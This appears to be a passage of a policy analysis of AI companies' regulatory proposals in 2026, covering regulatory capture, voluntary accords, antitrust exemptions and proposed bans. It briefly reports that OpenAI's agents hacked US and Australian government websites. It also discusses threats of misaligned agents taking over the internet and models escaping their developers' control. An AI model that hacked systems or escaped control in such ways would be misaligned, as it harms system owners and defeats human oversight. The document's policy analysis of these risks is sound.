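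Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10 and "information management", mostly withholding information, in 9. The status of technology executives and influence over the media came up in 7 each. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all.

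Some of the interview evidence supports the steering view. One interviewee thought announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another thought companies used them to show policymakers that somebody was already being thoughtful. Wei and colleagues also say that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

Other findings fit this view less well. The agenda-setting that interviewees described was largely about competition with China and the supposed conflict between safety and innovation, and little of it was about distant catastrophe. Some interviewees said companies preferred rules for particular uses of AI to rules for general-purpose models, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's proposal. No interviewee suggested that companies were seeking to capture policy through the structure of regulatory institutions,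 a category that would probably include moving regulation to an international forum. However, the study covered only US policy, so interviewees had little reason to discuss such a move.

The counts show which channels experts considered important but not whether any channel changed a law, and they come from a small, non-random sample. Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and they warn readers against concluding that it had. They also write that many companies support regulation less in private than in public, but they cite Perrigo's article among their evidence, so this adds little to what we already know about OpenAI.

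Wei and colleagues asked people what they had seen, whereas Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common arguments in support of capture were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). These are open arguments against regulation, so a company that steers governments by praising a future regulator would not need them, though it could combine them with such praise.

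The results depended a good deal on how the articles were chosen and labelled. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people first labelled each article separately, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

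Some evidence counts against this view. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. But any steering would happen mainly in speeches, essays and private meetings, which such comments do not record.

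Of these studies, *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) comes closest to addressing how voluntary measures could replace law. It examines how companies' privacy and safety techniques also work as "mechanisms of legal influence". Tran and colleagues cite it for the argument that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. This explains how voluntary measures could replace law, but showing that they did would require estimating how likely a law was with and without the voluntary measure, which none of these studies attempts.

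### What the voluntary American arrangements require

A voluntary commitment can improve the company's bargain in the worked example. If the company spends 2 to keep the commitment, and this lowers the chance of the domestic rule by another five points, it saves an expected 5. Several American arrangements from 2023 and 2026 could have served this purpose.

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, promised at the White House to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was again exempt.

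No authority could punish a company just for breaking these promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, but it would have to prove the deception. The companies said, however, that they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, which is more consistent with a step towards binding law than a substitute for it. The commitments also did not prevent a later binding rule. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 obliged developers of the largest models to report their training activities and safety-test results to the government, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

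Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that promotes safety research, identifies good practices and shares what it learns with governments. Members must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. The Forum is not a regulator, and its most severe penalty for a member is presumably expulsion.

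The Trump administration later arranged its own voluntary review. Techdirt, quoting Axios, reports that the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear about a framework for evaluating advanced models. Developers may choose to submit a new model to the government up to 30 days before its public release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had followed it.

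On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from the watchdog Hassabis had proposed in July. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of its money, because it would need expensive experts and a great deal of computing power. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had written two days earlier that nobody disputed the need for guardrails, only "who writes them".

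The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Its members fund this private organisation, but its power comes from the government. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body could adopt the same funding arrangement at once, but it would need Congress to pass a law to gain similar power. Until then, a developer could ignore an unwelcome test result or leave.

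The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. NDTV Profit listed its corporate signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers.

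- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and sees that repairs happen.

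Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

The accord covers more of what a company does than the 2023 commitments did, including its training and the work of its board. It also concerns systems that companies already run, and its clause about hacking describes something that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had just done. The charge that companies steer governments towards distant dangers therefore fits the accord badly. The charge that they steer governments towards unenforceable promises fits it as well as it fitted the 2023 commitments, except that this time the government hardly needed steering, because Trump had already dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax.

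### The critics' case against self-regulation

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, gives a version of the criticism that does not depend on anyone's motives. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that letting the industry shape its own regulation is still a mistake because even good intentions give way to commercial ambition.

Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei cited the supervisors who sit inside some banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI company paid them at its own rates, he argues, they would depend on its money, but if they earned a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company.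 Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators alone, but outsiders can do more by publishing than it implies. Although the evaluation lab Transluce has tested systems for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. Still, publicity works only if somebody with power responds, and Transluce could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

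Perhaps the strongest point for the steering view comes from Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that already tests some companies' models. He notes, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that agency. Instead, they are promising to write their own auditing criteria and choose their own evaluators. Since a public body for this work exists, the companies cannot say that private auditors were the only option. Stosz's employer could gain business from the companies' plan, so he has no obvious commercial reason to criticise it.

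Some critics prefer no law to a weak one, and others regard the two as equally bad. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* takes the second position. It calls for "bright line rules against the worst AI abuses", testing before deployment, limits on companies' use of personal data and stronger antitrust enforcement. Most of these measures would apply to products on sale today, and the bright line rules would be prohibitions. On this view, a voluntary accord can do harm even if every company keeps it, because it reduces public demand for stronger rules.

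### Whether voluntary steps fill a gap

The companies reply that they have asked for laws and not received them. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to the company's recent pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI's representatives have also argued that independent auditors are necessary if the government won't regulate. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest because he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. He adds that trying to win governments over does not make anyone dishonest.

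Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* describes federal AI safety regulation as "on indefinite hold", and companies have little reason to steer the federal government away from a law it has no intention of making. In the worked example, if a domestic rule costing 100 has only a 5% chance of being adopted, a company can expect to save at most 5 by eliminating that chance, which is no more than the endorsement costs. Companies might still try to steer the government if they expected the political mood to change, and Kokotajlo's complaint is about such a moment.

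There is also a principled case for private oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central government regulator could fall under the influence of special interests. These include AI companies, but also professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching, whose members might use the regulator to protect themselves. This is a fair warning against assuming that a state agency will serve the public. It is a weaker argument for the arrangements of 2026, in which the companies set the standards and no public authority appoints the auditor, because the industry can control those at least as easily.

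The argument that voluntary promises fill a gap left by legislatures is weaker for 2023. Senators were then drafting a licensing regime, the White House was preparing its executive order and the EU was negotiating the AI Act, so a voluntary promise could have displaced government rules. The argument also doesn't help a company in places where legislatures do act, such as California, or where the company's own lobbying helped to create the gap. It is most convincing from a company that supports a law that would make its own promises compulsory and penalise it for breaking them.

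## The view that the companies want rules that burden rivals

A company may also support a binding law because it can afford to comply and its challengers can't. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who now co-chairs his science and technology council, accused Amodei of this after Amodei published his second essay on pacing. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

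Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had said something similar in September, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. NDTV Profit quotes him calling this "moat digging". In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

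People can also worry about barriers to entry without accusing anyone of wanting them. Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that lawmakers could best expand competition in AI by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones.

### Why a company might want a costly rule

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. The state can do things for a company that the company cannot do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out. A few large companies with a lot at stake will organise to get this help, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses one of Stigler's examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

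The board kept airlines out by refusing them permission to fly, so the comparison fits licensing better than audits. The comparison applies more to what Altman and Microsoft requested in 2023 than to most of Amodei's plan, although Amodei now also wants the government to be able to block a release.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive. If the rule costs its rivals more, they raise their prices, produce less or leave the market, and the company can then charge more. If a rule adds $1 to a company's cost per unit but lets it raise its price by $3, the company earns $2 more on every unit it still sells. If its rivals' costs do not rise, the rule gives it no opportunity to raise its price, and it earns $1 less per unit.

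Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules can have sincere supporters too. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained from these laws because they had no legal competition that day. In AI, safety groups would be the Baptists and the large developers the bootleggers. Amodei may be both, since he makes the moral argument and runs a company that could profit from the rules.

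Some critics think the two groups are not separate. Sacks objected that METR, a non-profit evaluator that Amodei had suggested embedding in AI companies, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety advocacy. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose its evaluators. They are weaker evidence that the advocacy exists to help Anthropic, because both men were funding work on AI risk before the company was founded in 2021.

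### What an exemption does to the moat

In this invented example, a law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on audits and paperwork. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
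| $20 million | 50% | 0% |

The smallest company would probably close or sell itself to a larger one if it were not exempt. Because the exemption lets it pay nothing, the largest company spends $10 million and gains no protection against this rival. The law still burdens the middle company more than the largest, but a cost of 1.7% is too small to keep it from competing. Even a young company with little revenue would need well over $100 million to train a frontier model, so an audit bill of this size would seldom decide whether it could compete at that level.

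The $500 million line comes from a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require audits only of AI developers with revenue above that amount, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company supported the two sponsors' framework. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had also exempted weaker models, and Anthropic has proposed thresholds of its own. These limits count against the view that the companies are mainly trying to crush start-ups.

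Sacks's complaint about small custom models is harder to answer with a revenue threshold, because a large bank that adapts a small model for its own use could have far more than $500 million in revenue. But a law can also depend on a model's capabilities. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same draft, would put most of its duties on companies that train frontier models and the lightest duties on those that only use other companies' tools.

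Any exemption also carries a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their protections. A company that asks Congress to cover those models too could be acting on the same worry or trying to burden its rivals.

### Costs that fall on the companies themselves

Some of the rules that companies have requested would burden them with much more than paperwork. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the largest developers would undergo two audits a year and could pay up to $1 million for each day they failed to comply. Amodei's second essay suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

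Such a wait would hurt a leader more than an audit fee would. Townhall estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leaders had to wait 90 days, their rivals could close much of that gap. This part of Amodei's plan would protect the leaders only if the wait also applied to the companies behind them.

Anthropic has also already been subject to government restrictions on its models. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw two of its models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Amodei still proposed in November that the government be able to block training or releases. A company that only wanted to keep rivals out would probably have asked for something less risky to itself, unless it was confident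 that the government would treat it better next time.

The critics also disagree about how competitive the market is. Sacks wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly and claimed that their lead was growing. If so, they have little need for rules that burden rivals. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. Leading companies would have much more reason to want protection in the market Ferguson described.

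Townhall considers Meta, which has released powerful open models, the rival most at risk. But by Townhall's account, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never turned an annual profit, so Meta can pay for audits more easily than either of them. A rule restricting the release of open models could still hurt Meta, but the harm would come from the restriction, not from fixed costs.

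Regulation can also help smaller companies. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a small oligopoly already controls the technologies that AI applications depend on. It recommends setting rules in advance, which it considers likely to work better than bringing antitrust cases after the harm. Amodei has called equating regulation with regulatory capture ["an overly simplified picture"]. He is right that a rule can restrain powerful companies, but that does not show which of his own proposals would.

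Liability for harm is a more awkward subject for the companies. Townhall notes that Amodei asked for audits in his first essay but did not mention product liability, a producer's duty to pay for harm its products cause. An audit may cost a large company little more than a small one, whereas liability tends to grow with the number of people who use a product. Sacks preferred liability to an approval process. Strict EU rules on liability take effect on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

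Amodei's silence on liability is some evidence for this view, but someone who feared catastrophe might also give liability a low priority. Liability compensates people after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster on the scale he describes. A small developer could pay even less, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make it careful enough.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Ferguson was particularly suspicious because Anthropic wanted an antitrust exemption as well as regulation. Amodei's September essay had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" among competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller rival with a stake in the outcome, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

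Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down without an antitrust exemption. In his post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and such an agreement creates the legal risk. His advice is legally safe only if each company slows down independently, and then each has to worry that the other won't.

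Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed special treatment. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google.

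AI companies can probably share technical information without violating antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint slowdown carries more legal risk because it could limit what companies produce and when they release it. As Mondaq notes, a safety reason does not automatically make such a restriction legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Private companies could still sue even if federal agencies offered reassurance.

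The legal uncertainty that discourages developers from cooperating may affect start-ups most, because they have less money for legal review, according to an article in Just Security. An exemption for contact between security researchers at different companies could therefore help small developers.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an exemption in July. Senator Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented it largely as a defence against distillation, in which foreign developers send huge numbers of queries to American models and train their own on the answers. But the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader. It would let companies exchange information about serious security risks, including loss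 of human control over an AI system, and agree to delay or limit training, development or release to reduce those risks.

Companies would have to notify the antitrust division in writing before an agreed delay, and describe the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase security risks overall.

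These conditions are serious, but the bill has gaps. Companies would have to notify the division but not wait for its approval, and the public could not see the notices. The bill expressly says it does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but that clause refers only to the exchange of information and assistance. Two large developers might therefore agree to withhold their models from a smaller rival and try to defend the agreement as a security measure, though they would still have to prove that was its purpose.

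The exemption alone would not protect the companies well from competition. Companies that agreed to slow down could not bind anyone outside the agreement, and outsiders could use the delay to catch up. Ferguson's objection therefore depends on the exemption being combined with regulation that holds outsiders back.

Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office listed. Its statement praised the sharing of threat intelligence and work on common standards but did not mention a slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would cover considerably more than the conversations for which Amodei had sought a waiver.

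*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The House passed its version of the bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

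### What each view predicts

Companies trying to steer governments away from binding law would likely oppose it whenever it came close to passing. Companies trying to burden rivals would likely support some binding laws, especially those with fixed costs, and try to narrow any exemption for small developers. A company that sincerely wants rules for powerful systems would likely accept such an exemption as long as the law still covered every dangerous model.

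Opposition to liability is weaker evidence of which of the two selfish motives a large company has, since either would lead it to resist liability. A request for protection from lawsuits in exchange for passing an audit would be stronger evidence, because it would replace a cost that grows with the company's size with one that hardly does.

| Proposed rule | If support was meant for more powerful systems | If the aim is to steer governments | If the aim is to burden rivals |
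|---|---|---|---|
| A binding law that applies now | Supports it for dangerous models if competitors are bound too; may oppose it for weaker ones | Opposes, weakens or delays it | Supports it if the costs are fixed; opposes it if they grow with the company |
| A binding law that exempts small developers | Supports it if it still covers every dangerous model | Opposes it, because it still binds the company | Loses interest, or tries to narrow the exemption |
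| A voluntary code | Accepts it as a first step and keeps asking for a law | Supports it as a substitute for law | Shows little interest unless rivals must also comply |
| Liability for harm | Accepts it, but also wants rules that prevent harm | Opposes it | Opposes it, or offers audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits |

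## Whether any company proposal would forbid something

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed rules that would forbid developers from doing something, at least temporarily, but neither had proposed a permanent ban on building any kind of AI.

Restrictions on developers differ in what it takes to lift them. A conditional block stops a release or a training run until the developer meets a safety condition, and it can work like a prohibition if nobody knows how to meet that condition. A speed limit makes the developer wait before taking a step, however good its safeguards are, so it is a prohibition only while the wait lasts. A permanent ban is always a prohibition because it makes the step illegal for good.

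### What each text proposes

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation of the most powerful models, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) turned his safety ideas into a proposal for Congress. By mid-July, Hassabis and Altman had also published plans, and *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared them with Amodei's. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Amodei published two essays on pacing, one in September and one on 30 November, the same day OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*.

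The last two rows of the table show texts that no company wrote, for comparison. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that such AI could kill everyone, published a draft treaty to halt progress towards it.

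| Text | What it would forbid | Threshold | Who decides | Who enforces | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Deployment beyond an agency's limits; perhaps growth above a yearly rate | A "significant" capability, with no figure | An international agency; developers would agree on the rate | The agency | No date; voluntary steps first |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Deploying a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | The US government, after outside tests | The US government | When Congress passes a law |
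| Hassabis's and Altman's plans, by July 2026 | Open access to models that are too dangerous | The small class of most powerful models | A US-led standards body | The same body | Once the body exists |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Releasing or using a model that poses an imminent risk | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or badly injured | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The federal courts | When Congress passes it |
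| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress above a rate not yet set | No figure | Companies and governments together | Governments, where they legislate | Evaluators at Anthropic at once; the rest later |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Unsafe training and deployment; for 60 to 90 days, using a new model to improve later ones | "Significantly greater capabilities" for the wait | A government agency | The US government | When Congress passes a law |
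| OpenAI, November 2026 | Passing a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards; superintelligence too far beyond people | Perplexity and other tests, with no figure | "Society" | Nobody named | No date |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence, permanently | AI that matches or exceeds human cognition, or could dominate people | Congress, in the law itself | The US government | When Congress passes it |
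| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, until it is safe | 10²⁴ FLOP for training | A coalition led by the United States and China | Member states, with joint verification | When states join |

OpenAI's 2023 proposal is the only company text in the table that would have given power to an agency run jointly by many states. Constantin reported that by July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted the United States in charge. The international part of Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules on AI risk, share chips and deny them to adversaries. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so no coalition body could stop a developer. The clearest prohibition in this part of the essay would apply to the countries denied chips.

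### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Amodei wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test each covered model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could "block or deter" deployment if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

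Amodei's proposal is weaker than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to get its model tested, but it could apparently release the model unless the government stopped it. Altman's 2023 licensing plan was stricter in this respect.

The word "deter" makes the proposal even less strict. If a government can only deter a release by fining the company, the company can still go ahead if it expects to earn more than the fine. Anthropic wanted fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such fines would make defiance expensive, but the government would have to block the release to forbid it.

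The framework would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also had either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A laboratory that trained a model at three times that scale, but earned $100 million a year and spent $600 million a year on research, would be exempt regardless of what the model could do. Anthropic acknowledged that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and said that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

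Amodei wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. He also allowed for stricter rules later, when the most powerful systems might be less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he gave no test for deciding when that point had come.

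The June essay proposes one outright ban, on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The ban would bind soldiers and police officers rather than AI developers, and Amodei accepted that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies. The one prohibition Altman endorsed in 2023 also concerned weapons.

The October draft bill, which showed how the framework might look as law, would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce Department officials who found such a danger would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists only three dangers that could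 justify an order: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. The bill omits automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, although Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI was helping to build its successors.

In September, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far above the threshold for harm in his company's bill, but a judge might well decide that a danger six months away is not imminent. A government that shared Amodei's fear could therefore have failed to get an order under the bill.

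In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted several critics who had read the draft. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that officials would have to explain in detail why nothing else would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act. WLRN reported that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

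Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that officials never use it. He added that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement. Cimino also said the company was still working on ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry, because some of Amodei's ideas were too new to be in the draft.

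Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. The government had forced it to withdraw models in June, and Bullock noted that a president who disliked a company could abuse an emergency power. But that risk does not explain the draft's other gaps. The draft required auditors only to register with the Commerce Department, whereas Amodei had asked in June for auditors that the government would authorise and inspect. Bullock thought that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A draft bill is probably better evidence than an essay of what a company will settle for, since Congress could pass the bill as written.

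### The plans from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. This is a conditional block, though a mild version might let a company keep selling a dangerous model to vetted customers. Constantin found that the three disagreed mainly about how much power the federal government should have, and that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release outright.

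OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and that Altman met congressional leaders that week. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's first pacing essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Singh (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. A law can make tests and reports mandatory without ever stopping a release, so this call does not show whether OpenAI wanted the law to forbid anything.

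### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He gave no figure for the limits. Only Anthropic's commitment to evaluators took effect at once, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators worked on laws, since laws take time.

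The November essay is more specific. It proposes a federal law based on five principles, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the proposal.

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
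- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make this wait much longer.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

This goes well beyond the June framework, which concerned deployment. A developer can learn a lot from a dangerous model, or lose control of it, before any customer uses it, so a power to stop training matters more as AI does more of the research. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) gave much of its space to calls for a ban, but acknowledged that Amodei's plan had more detail and more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

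The 60- to 90-day wait comes closest to a prohibition, because no safeguard would shorten it. Amodei meant it to prevent what he called "full RSI". Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this for mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters data. In full RSI, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thought it would be dangerous for any company to do this.

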